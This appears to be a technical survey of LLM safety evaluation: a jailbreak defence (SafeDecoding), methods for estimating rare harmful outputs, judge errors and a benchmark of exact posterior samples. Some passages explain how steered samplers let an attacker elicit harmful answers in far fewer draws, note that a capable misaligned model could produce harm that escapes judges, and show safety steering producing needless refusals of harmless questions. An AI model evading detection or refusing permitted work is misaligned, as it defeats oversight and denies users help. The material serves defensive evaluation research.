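In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They noticed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, tokens that begin a refusal are still among the model's more likely next tokens. Their method raises the probability of these tokens.

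It first creates a more cautious copy of the model by fine-tuning it on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. During generation, both models compute probabilities for the next token, and the sampler considers only tokens that rank highly in both. If p1 is the cautious model, each of these tokens gets the score

p0(token) + α (p1(token) − p0(token)),

and the sampler rescales the scores to sum to one. At α = 1 this follows the cautious model, and larger values exaggerate the difference between the two. For example, suppose the original model starts to refuse with probability 0.2 and the cautious one with probability 0.5. With α = 2, the combined probability is 0.8.

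Xu and colleagues tested the method on five open models against six kinds of attack. They report that it reduced harmful answers more than six other defences did and kept the models helpful on ordinary requests. The models had about 7 billion parameters and the attacks were all known by early 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

The method has no potential for the finished answer and does not weight its samples, so it does not sample from a posterior. It acts only on the first few tokens, and the original model generates the rest, so it works only if answers that begin as refusals remain refusals. Whoever runs the model must also apply the method, so anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

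### What steering costs

Extra particles, candidates and checks take computation. McCurdy and colleagues compare their models' writing speed with the reading speed of language learners, which is 70 to 90 words per minute. With 32 particles, their smaller models wrote more than 100 words per minute, but the 8-billion-parameter model wrote only 60. Methods that resample at the end of each reasoning step are slowed further because particles with short steps have to wait for those with long ones. SafeDecoding adds little computation because it steers only the first few tokens.

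Steering can also make harmless answers worse. In the grammar experiments with several constructions, using 32 particles instead of one raised accuracy from 49% to 78% but modestly lowered the average ratings for appropriateness (from 4.12 to 3.94) and relevance (from 4.20 to 4.02). Safety steering carries a greater risk, because a refusal satisfies almost any safety classifier. Xu and colleagues warn that applying their method to every token could make a model overly conservative, which is partly why they use it only at the start of an answer.

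A small calculation shows how a classifier's mistakes can turn into refusals. Suppose a model answers a harmless medical question helpfully 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. If a safety classifier accepts every refusal but only one in twenty of the helpful answers, refusals make up

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%

of the posterior. The sampler has done exactly what the potential specifies, and a test that counts only harmful answers would not detect the loss. To detect it, developers also have to test the steered model on harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

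## Estimating how often a model produces a rare harmful answer

Developers who train or steer a model towards safety need to know how often it still fails. For a single question, this is the probability Z that the base model's answer is harmful. Safety tests often sample only one answer per question, so a model that answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 times has a 99.99% chance of looking safe on it. Some tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The toy model would then always start with token a and end well, so its measured rate of bad endings would be zero instead of 5.9%.

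Rare failures matter because people use models so much. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Even if only one message in a thousand carried this risk, users would get two or three harmful answers a day on average.

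Single-attempt figures are still common. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, scores 54 models on the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds in one attempt. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance is 1.4%. Repeated sampling is needed to learn how the risk grows with more attempts, because different patterns of success can produce the same average. If every attack works 1.4% of the time, 100 attempts with any one of them have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1.4% of the attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating an attack makes no difference.

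### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models with safety training, without using jailbreaks. They sampled 10,000 answers to each question to measure the effect of repeated sampling. A judge (a small language model fine-tuned for grading) scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer.

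| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures count the questions that got at least one harmful answer but don't measure how often each question got one, so a question with one harmful answer in 10,000 samples counts the same as a question with 5,000. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per question the order reversed.

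Some of the hits may be mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of the questions that a model always answered safely would still show at least one "harmful" answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate on that model, since a false positive rate above about two in 100,000, spread evenly over the questions, would have pushed its figure past 17.9%. The judge may make more mistakes on other models, especially if they often comply only in part.

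Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found that attacks with a fixed prompt succeed more often when more answers are sampled and when those answers are more diverse.

### Sampling from a more harmful copy

Ten thousand answers per question take a lot of compute to generate, and they are still too few to estimate the rate of a one-in-a-million failure. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, with a proposal q that is a copy of the model steered to produce harmful answers more often. As before, each harmful answer y gets the weight p0(y)/q(y), harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of Z.

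Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully with probability 0.0001, and the copy does so half the time. If the copy makes every harmful answer 5,000 times more likely, each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about five million answers for the same precision, and 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

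Real steered copies raise the probability of some harmful answers much more than others, so the reduction in samples is smaller. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also tends to make the weights less equal. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

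The evidence is stronger for the more common failures. At a probability of 0.001, the 10,000 reference samples contain about ten hits, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. At 0.0001, they contain about one hit, and the interval after one hit runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. The comparison also excludes questions with no hits in the reference samples. A question with a true probability of 0.00001 therefore has only about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

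The method also works for failures that do not involve dangerous requests. Angell and colleagues asked two of the models 20 leading questions designed to elicit flattery and 20 designed to elicit invented facts. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was greatest for the rarer failures. All these experiments used single questions and models that do not reason before answering. An AI agent's record of a long task contains many more tokens, which would make the sample weights more unequal. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers need the developer's cooperation unless the model is open.

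### Rewordings and unseen questions

An accurate estimate for one question may be a poor guide to the same question worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 of the questions, asking for ordinary paraphrases rather than attacks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability was below one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 0.28.

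These examples compare the original with the worst of 25 versions, so they show the range, not the typical change. The lowest estimates are also hard to trust. For another question put to Phi-4, one estimate is five in a trillion, and checking it directly would take hundreds of billions of answers. High estimates are easy to check, and when the researchers sampled answers directly from the model, using the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner.

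A single wording can account for nearly all the risk. If one of 25 wordings produces the harmful answer with probability 0.19 and each of the others does so with probability one in a million, the average is 0.0076. A tester who tried only one of the other 24 would underestimate the average by a factor of 7,600.

Estimates for many questions can still support a forecast. Let F(τ) be the share of questions whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

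1 − F(τ)ⁿ,

if the new questions come independently from the same source. For example, if 1% of the tested questions have a probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that 100 new ones include at least one such question. An earlier forecasting method by Jones and colleagues relied on the probability of a fixed, hand-written answer as a substitute for the probability of harm. The weighted estimates remove the need for this substitute.

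Angell and colleagues tested the forecast by estimating F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicting the risk for the other 70%. The predictions were close at several values of τ. However, a random split puts versions of almost every question in both groups, so the test shows that forecasts carry over to new wordings but does not show whether they carry over to new subjects. Real users may also ask very different questions from those in a safety benchmark.

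### Splitting a rare event into steps

Importance sampling tries to reach a rare event in one jump. Splitting replaces the jump with a series of steps, each of which is fairly likely given the one before. Parulekar and Liu set out the formula in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). If s(y) is a score for harmfulness and L1 < L2 < … < LK are rising levels, with the last one marking real harm, then

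p(s ≥ LK) = p(s ≥ L1) × p(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) × … × p(s ≥ LK | s ≥ LK−1).

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers and sets the first level at the score that the top 100 reach. The tester drops the other 900 and copies each survivor ten times. The copies then need to become different from each other without falling below the level. One way is to cut a copy at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and keep the new version only if it still reaches the level. The tester next sets a second level at the score that the top 100 of the new population reach, and continues in this way. If 80 of the 1,000 answers reach the harmful level after five such rounds, the estimate is

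0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.0000008,

or eight in ten million.

The number of steps has a large effect on how many answers are needed. The table shows how many it takes to estimate a probability of one in a million with a typical error of 10%, assuming the answers at every level are independent.

| Steps | Probability of each step | Answers per step | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
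| 2 | 0.001 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 30,000 | 89,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5,400 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

In practice the copies remain similar to one another, so splitting takes more computation than it would if they were independent. Splitting also needs a score that rises gradually. The StrongREJECT judge gives only five scores, which leaves two levels between a complete refusal and the threshold of 0.75. If nearly all answers score zero, even reaching the first level is a rare event.

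*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (August 2026), which shares four authors with the weighted ensemble paper, combines levels with the twist functions of Zhao and colleagues. The levels provide examples for training a twist even when there are no hits. About 100 of 10,000 answers will pass a level with probability 0.01, and a first twist can be trained on those. Sampling with this twist can produce many more answers above the first level, and some of them will pass the second and provide examples for the next twist. Errors in the twists do not bias the final estimate of Z, provided the twists stay fixed during the final run and never rule out a possible hit.

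Liu and colleagues propose a simpler alternative in their later paper. Weighted ensemble sampling draws every token from the base model, but pauses at intervals to sort the partial texts into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of particles while keeping the group's total weight unchanged. In the toy model, about 90 of 100 particles start with a and ten start with b. Giving each group 50 particles leaves a weight of 0.9/50 = 0.018 on each a and 0.1/50 = 0.002 on each b. The expected weight of bad endings is still

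50 × 0.01 × 0.018 + 50 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.059,

but five times as many particles now explore the route that usually ends badly. The method requires no training, and its estimate is unbiased however one forms the groups. Liu and colleagues group early partial texts by the model's internal activations, because a harm score says little about the first few words, and later switch to the harm score.

Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies prompts together with their answers, using adaptively chosen severity levels. Research on rare events over random prompts, such as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), addresses a different problem because the input varies rather than the sampled answer.

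### Unusual texts from a small story model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted methods that physicists use to study rare events in molecules. They studied how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read, or text with an extremely high or low probability under the model, from a single story opening. They measured reading difficulty with a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences.

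They used a series of reward targets instead of fixed levels, with β moving away from zero in ten stages in each direction. To sample each target, they repeatedly rewrote the end of a text, as in the splitting example, and accepted or rejected the new version according to its reward. Neighbouring targets overlap, so texts sampled from one also give information about the next. The statistical method MBAR uses these overlaps to estimate all the normalising constants together and to reweight the texts to match the base model's distribution.

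The researchers gave this method and ordinary sampling similar budgets of roughly 400 million tokens per property. Ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million stories, but few or none were in the extremes. The new method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower, and its confidence intervals in the extremes were much narrower relative to the estimates. However, the chains of rewritten texts had not fully converged. Doubling their length changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full value, and the researchers conclude only that these estimates are likely the right order of magnitude.

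Many of the "stories" that the formula rated hardest to read were nonsense in which one syllable repeats dozens of times. They got this rating because the formula counts letters per word. The model still gave some of them a high probability, apparently because repetition is easy to predict once it has started. Reading rare texts can thus reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for. In this case, a program can watch for signs of the failure with little compute by counting repeated tokens while the model is still writing.

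Dorman and colleagues say that when a property is almost always absent, the search needs a smoother substitute to guide it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried the method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000 and got no hits. They argue that rewriting parts of existing texts rarely produces a very different kind of text.

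### Mistakes by the judge

All these methods estimate how often the judge flags answers as harmful, which may differ from how often they are harmful. As with steering, false positives matter most when the property is rare. If the true probability is one in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured probability is about 11 times the true one, and drawing more samples will not correct the error.

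With importance sampling, a single false positive can greatly inflate the estimate. If the steered copy refuses half the time and the original nearly always refuses, an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one such refusal as harmful among 500 samples adds about 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate. If the true probability is 0.0001, that error is 40 times as large. People can find such mistakes by reading the flagged samples with the largest weights.

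Missed harm is harder to find because it is among the many answers the judge marked as safe. If the judge fails to recognise one kind of harm, the estimate for that kind is zero with any sampler. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that escape detection.

The choice of threshold also affects the estimate, even if the judge's scores are sound. *AI Security Literacy* (2026) reports that raising a toxicity threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of prompts counted as toxic in one collection from 35.6% to 12.4%, a factor of about three. The effect can be larger for rare events. In one of the story experiments by Liu and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 on the classifier's scale raised the measured rate of toxic stories almost sevenfold.

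### Missed kinds of failure and unstable estimates

A steered copy may produce many harmful answers of one kind and hardly any of another, like the earlier toy proposal that nearly always starts with "a". Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with probability 0.00005, for a total of 0.0001. The copy produces the first kind in half of its samples, but the second only once in 10,000. With 500 samples, about 95% of runs contain no failure of the second kind and give an estimate close to 0.00005, half the true value. In the other runs, the second kind usually appears once with a weight of 0.5, which adds 0.001 and makes the estimate about ten times too high. A tester who repeats the procedure a few times will probably see the same low value each time and conclude that it is reliable.

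Yang and colleagues identify this problem as the central difficulty in designing a proposal. They sample from a modified copy of the model, and use the effective sample size of the weights to adjust how far the copy moves from the original. Training needs no examples of the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, with training included.

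The estimates were still rough. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the true value on average. An estimate of one in 100 million is therefore compatible with anything from about one in six million to one in 1.6 billion. Checking for a token is also easier than checking for harm.

Liu and colleagues compared several ways to estimate how often a small story model continues one opening with a toxic story, giving each a budget of 14,336 samples. Of about a million ordinary samples, 13 were toxic, which gave a reference value of 12.4 in a million. The first three rows of the table summarise 40 runs per method, and the last row is calculated from the reference value.

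| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation, per million | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 12.5% |
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | 16.7 | 37.2 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.9% |
| Ordinary sampling | 12.4 | 29.4 | 84% |

The averages are all close to the reference, but a tester usually has only one run. For twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the standard deviation is so large that a few very high runs must account for at least half of the average, so a typical run underestimates the rate. Nearly half of the samples from the first two methods were toxic, yet their estimates varied more than those from ordinary sampling would, so a high hit rate doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. The weighted ensemble depended on good groups, and with random groups it gave an estimate of zero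 in 91% of runs.

In a second test, on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate, the steered copy's average estimates were 31% and 44% too low for two types of harmful request and 129% too high for a third. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an estimate of zero in every run for the third type, although the true probability was about 0.25%. These results are weak evidence against the steered copy in general, because here it was hardly more harmful than the original. On the disinformation request, it gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time and the original did so 2.6% of the time.

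Samples collected for one definition of harm can also give misleading estimates when the definition changes. Liu and colleagues reused their toxic stories to estimate the probability of a broader class that included milder ones. For the broadest class, the estimates from the steered copy and from twisted sequential Monte Carlo were about 60% too low, because both methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced milder ones. The weighted ensemble was usually within a few per cent. Similarly, in research on memorised training data, *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test which counts only exact copies misses much of the risk that near-exact copies reveal.

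Comparing a sampler with exact samples can expose kinds of failure it missed, but exact samples of a very rare failure take a lot of computation to collect. Without them, a high estimate is more trustworthy than a low one. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would be too high. If the judge is right, an estimate of 0.0001 is therefore good evidence that the true probability is at least 0.000005. No similar rule limits how often an estimate comes out far too low. With ordinary sampling, 10,000 answers without a harmful one show with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 0.0003. A low estimate from a steered copy gives no such upper limit unless the tester can show that none of the weights could be very large.

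## How faithful a sampler must be for each use

The samplers in the previous section often missed whole kinds of failure, and testers without exact posterior samples could not tell. In November 2026, Xun and colleagues released PosteriorBench, a benchmark with exact samples for 21 tasks, which lets testers measure these errors. How much they matter depends on what the samples are for.

### A benchmark with exact posterior samples

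Collecting exact samples of rare outputs requires a small model, short replies and properties that a program can check. The samples come from Qwen3.5-0.8B's replies to 20 real user prompts, mentioned in the first section. There are one billion replies in total, each at most 50 tokens long. A text search labelled every reply for seven properties, including a swear word, a Chinese character, a mention of goblins and a word repeated three times in a row. Each property stands in for a broader kind of unwanted behaviour, such as switching language. Each of the 21 tasks pairs a prompt with a property, and the probability that a reply has the property ranges from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

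A method may sample from the model and learn whether each reply is a hit, but not how close a miss was. Xun and colleagues argue that most unwanted behaviour is all-or-nothing, since an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. The rule excludes methods that need a graded score, such as the multilevel method in the previous section.

Each method must produce a sampler that can also compute the probability of any given reply. The researchers count the model runs used to build the sampler. Generating a reply, scoring one and training on one each count as one run. The finished sampler may use at most two runs per reply, and at least 10% of its replies must be hits.

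Fidelity is measured by comparing only the sampler's hits with the posterior. Forward KL is computed on 250 held-out real hits, and reverse KL on up to 128 of the sampler's own. Each reply contributes at most 50 nats to the forward KL average. A sampler that fails to meet the 10% requirement is scored as if it always returned the same hit, written by another language model, which gives it the maximum forward KL of 50 nats.

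### Cheap methods stop improving

Prompting and steering improved little beyond about 100,000 runs, when they were still far from the posterior. With few runs, fine-tuning on hits mostly failed the 10% requirement, but it caught up after about a million runs and kept improving. A million runs gave it a median of 304 hits per task to train on.

No earlier training method clearly beat it. GFlowNet fine-tuning, contrastive twist learning and three methods related to distributional policy gradients nearly always had higher KL in both directions for the same number of runs. The one exception was GFlowNet fine-tuning at its largest budget, where its reverse KL was lower by less than one standard error. These methods learn from hits in their own samples, and on the eight rarest tasks the original model produces fewer than one hit per 10,000 replies.

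Contrastive twist learning did best on two of Zhao and colleagues' three tasks, but there it learned from a classifier's graded score rather than yes-or-no labels.

Requiring frequent hits causes part of the difficulty. When Xun and colleagues lowered the required hit rate to 1%, an earlier, less heavily trained version of the model fine-tuned on hits could qualify. With 500,000 runs, this reduced the method's average forward KL from 10.0 to 4.6 nats and its reverse KL from 17.2 to 7.4. Few of the other training methods' failed runs met the lower requirement, and most of those failed runs never produced a hit in 1,024 replies.

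Whether steering worked depended more on what the property was than on how rare it was. In a wider set of 108 pairs, steering always met the 10% requirement for swearing, em dashes, Chinese characters and repeated words. It always failed for ChatGPT, goblins and phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y".

### Choosing and combining samplers

For the prompting methods, another language model wrote many candidate system prompts, and the researchers compared ways of picking one. Picking the prompt with the highest hit rate gave the worst KL in both directions. The best rule also used the importance weights of the hits. If q(S) is the sampler's hit rate, then

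average of log(p0(y)/q(y)) over the sampler's hits = log p(S) − log q(S) − reverse KL.

Adding log q(S) to both sides gives log p(S) minus the reverse KL. Since p(S) is the same for every candidate, this sum ranks candidates by reverse KL even when p(S) is unknown. The researchers estimated the sum from 16 replies per candidate and adjusted the estimate for candidates with few hits.

In one task, the model writes a book review, and a reply counts as a hit if it contains an em dash. The prompt with the highest hit rate was an instruction to put em dashes around section headings. The better rule selected an instruction to use them within ordinary prose, which produced far fewer hits, but those hits were more natural.

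Picking a prompt at random for each reply, from a set of up to 16, covered more of the posterior than using any single prompt. On a task that counts swearing in explanations of the phrase "get sandbagged", this lowered forward KL from 25.1 to 14.2 nats. Across tasks, reverse KL stayed about the same.

The other improvement was composition with the original model, which comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For the first L tokens, the sampler draws each token from a blend of the two models,

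(1 − α) q(token) + α p0(token),

and the original model then writes the rest alone. In the toy model, suppose a sampler starts with b 99.9% of the time and always ends badly. With α = 0.5 and L = 1, it starts with b 55% of the time, and the original model chooses the ending. The hit rate falls from 100% to 28%, but the share of hits that start with a rises from 0.1% to 1.6%, and the forward KL of the hits falls from 0.63 to 0.22 nats. The posterior share is 15%, so composition corrects only part of the error.

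Composition also limits the importance weights. Tokens from the original model leave the weight unchanged, and each blended token multiplies it by at most 1/α. With α = 0.5 and four blended tokens, no weight can exceed 16. A tester who draws 10,000 replies without a hit can then say with 95% confidence that the true probability is below about 0.005. This upper limit is valid, but 10,000 ordinary samples without a hit would give one 16 times lower. With 32 blended tokens, the largest possible weight is over four billion, so the limit is useless.

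Xun and colleagues found that composition lowered both KL divergences for every method they tested, and generally helped most where KL was high. They suggest that these samplers push the model too hard towards the property, so moving back towards the original model recovers some of what they miss.

### Larger models and longer replies

To test whether the results depended on the model being so small, the researchers tried prompting and steering on two tasks each with Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. KL was still high, the same rule for choosing prompts worked best, and composition still helped. Training at this scale was too expensive to test.

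They also tried two properties that only a language model can judge: encouraging the user to commit suicide, and falsely claiming to have a human body. Replies could run to 2,048 tokens, and two judges had to agree on each hit. Every method did worse than on the main benchmark, partly because KL adds up over the tokens of a long reply, although the properties' probabilities, 0.00022 and 0.00086, were not especially low. For the suicide property, directly instructing the model to do it failed the 10% requirement in every run. Fine-tuning on hits passed only after the model had overfitted to its training examples.

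Xun and colleagues acknowledge that simple properties cannot represent every kind of behaviour, and that a method with poor scores could still do well on particular behaviours. They also call KL a coarse measure, since samplers with equally high KL may differ in how useful their samples are. The compute figures somewhat understate what prompting requires, because they leave out the runs of the other model that wrote the prompts.

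### What each user needs

Suppose a model has 100 equally likely kinds of harmful answer, with a total probability of one in 10,000. A sampler produces harmful answers half the time, but only of one kind. The distribution of its harmful answers has a reverse KL of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats and an infinite forward KL unless the forward KL is capped.

Suitability depends on the use when a sampler produces only one kind of failure, accounting for 1% of a model's harmful answers. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws on average, someone who wants just one can use the sampler to get it in an average of two draws. Someone who uses the sampler to estimate risk gets one in a million, which is 100 times too low. Someone who retrains the model on the samples may remove that kind of failure completely but reduce the total rate of harmful answers by only 1%.

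| Use | What the sampler must provide | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one harmful answer | One usable hit within the available attempts | Every other kind of hit, and all proportions |
| Estimating risk | Every common kind of hit, without extreme weights | The proportions, if the weights can correct them |
| Retraining a model | Many kinds of failure that the model really produces | Exact proportions |
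| Steering a product | A good reply nearly every time, at low cost | Some good replies that never appear |

For retraining, both directions of KL matter. A sampler with high forward KL leaves some failures out of the training data, and one with high reverse KL fills the data with failures that the model would rarely produce.

A stock of real failures may not be enough either. Xun and colleagues tested a sampler that returns a random hit from those collected for fine-tuning. Every hit is an exact posterior sample, but the sampler gets the maximum forward KL of 50 because none of the 250 reference replies is in its stock. Fine-tuning on the same hits gave lower KL in both directions on every task, so the model had learned more than the examples. The stock would still be enough for an attacker, who needs only one hit.

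A product needs a much higher hit rate than the benchmark's 10%, because each miss either reaches a customer or requires another attempt. However, the developer can do more preparation. A million preparatory runs is a small number for a service that answers billions of messages, provided the same sampler works for all of them. The benchmark builds a separate sampler for each task, so it does not test whether one sampler can work across tasks.

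### Why evaluators need more fidelity than attackers

An attacker needs 1/q(S) draws on average to get a hit, whatever the KL. For estimation, the theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) puts the number at roughly e to the power KL(posterior ‖ q), and with fewer draws the estimate tends to be too low. This divergence splits into two parts:

KL(posterior ‖ q) = KL(posterior ‖ hits of q) + log(1/q(S)).

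The number of draws is therefore about e^KL/q(S), where KL is now the forward KL of the hits, as in the benchmark. The factor e^KL accounts for the extra draws that estimation needs. The table applies both formulas to one sampler of each type on the book review task, where 2.5% of ordinary replies contain an em dash.

| Sampler | Hit rate | Forward KL | Draws to get one hit | Draws to estimate the probability |
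|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.5% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned on hits | 18% | 0.4 | 6 | 8 |
| Prompt chosen by the better rule | 17% | 11.2 | 6 | 430,000 |
| Prompt chosen by hit rate | 99% | 23.0 | 1 | 10 billion |

The last column gives only the order of magnitude at which estimates start to be reliable. Of the four, the prompt with the highest hit rate is by far the worst for estimation, much worse than not steering at all.

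*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rough threshold with an exact condition. As events get rarer or problems larger, the estimate becomes accurate if and only if the ratio posterior(y)/q(y), for a text y drawn from the posterior, is almost always small compared with the number of draws. For ordinary sampling the ratio is 1/p(S), so the expected number of hits must become large.

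The difference matters for the toy sampler that always ends badly but starts with "a" 99.9% of the time. Its KL from the posterior is 5.4 nats, which suggests that about 230 draws are needed. But 85% of posterior samples start with "b", and for those the ratio is 847. With 230 draws, there is an 80% chance that "b" never appears and the estimate is far too low.

The benchmark's samplers made the same kind of error. Xun and colleagues used about 960 draws from each sampler to estimate the probability of the property it targeted. At their best, the two strongest prompting methods were off by an average of 3 to 4.5 nats, a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning on hits was off by 1.4 nats, a factor of four, at its largest budget. Samplers for which 960 draws should have been enough had a median error of 7%, while the others mostly underestimated the probability.

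Even the fine-tuned sampler is not worth building to estimate a probability for a single prompt. At its largest budget of about four million runs, it draws about three million ordinary replies to collect its training hits. On the rarest task, these replies contain about 30 hits, and counting them already gives the probability with a typical error of 18%. A sampler would save an evaluator effort only if it took far fewer runs to build or worked on many prompts.

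An attacker can use even samplers that fail the benchmark. On one task about goblins, steering produced hits 2% of the time, so it received the failing score. That is still 180 times the original rate, and it cuts the average number of draws needed for a hit from about 9,000 to 50.

### Hits that are no use to an attacker

Searching for a word does not check whether the rest of the text makes sense. On the "get sandbagged" task, one of the steered model's hits was a string of mostly invented words, including a swear word, that the original model would practically never write. The sampler had a reverse KL of 47.3 nats, compared with 4.3 for the model fine-tuned on hits, whose sample replies at least read like explanations of the phrase.

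Similarly, a judge may flag a reply as harmful because it seems to comply, even though its instructions would not work. If the judge flags half of a sampler's replies but only one flagged reply in 1,000 is usable, an attacker needs 2,000 draws on average to get a usable one. The attacker must also recognise it, which for a technical question may take knowledge they lack.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that getting past a model's safeguards often made its answers less useful. This loss of usefulness gives less protection with stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% of benchmark performance for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Losses were larger on tasks that require more reasoning. Both papers study altered prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about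 altered sampling.

Low reverse KL means that an answer is typical of the model's answers that have the property, but a weak model's typical answer may still be wrong. An attacker therefore needs a capable model as well as a good sampler.

### Whether a harmful answer exists

An evaluator may ask only whether the model can give a harmful answer at all. Almost any text has some tiny probability, so the question needs a threshold. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, ask whether there is a single response y that a judge calls harmful and that satisfies

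p0(y) ≥ ε × (average probability of a sampled text of the same length).

Here p0 includes any restrictions the sampling settings place on token choice. The comparison must use texts of the same length because longer texts have lower probabilities.

A single harmful response is enough to show that a model can produce one. Anyone can read the response and check its probability regardless of how the search found it, so the search doesn't need importance weights or coverage of other failures. Lin and colleagues searched for harmful responses to 128 prompts in eight open models. On Llama-3.1-8B, a directed search found one for 24.2% of the prompts, compared with 11.7% for ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens.

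If the search finds nothing, it may have ruled out every response above the threshold or run out of time. The table shows how often each happened with a limit of ten minutes per prompt.

| Model | Found a harmful response | Ran out of time | Completed the search without finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 70% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 41% | 45% |

The larger model may be safer, but its search was also easier to complete, because the model had fewer likely tokens at each step and shorter refusals. Lin and colleagues call their method a "falsification tool" and not a way to verify safety. Checking every response is rarely possible, since ten choices at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ texts. The search is difficult even without having to judge harm. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) shows that for an older type of language model, no algorithm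 can always determine whether any text has a probability above a given threshold.

Even a completed search does not show that harmful answers are rare, because the threshold applies to one response at a time. A million differently worded harmful answers, each with probability 10⁻¹², have a total probability of 10⁻⁶, but none exceeds a threshold of 10⁻¹¹. In the toy model, the average probability of a sampled text is 0.80. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.08 and neither bad ending reaches it, although together they make up 5.9% of the output. Lin and colleagues say ε = 0.0001 corresponds to harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but they define ε by comparing the probabilities of single texts, which does not give a frequency.

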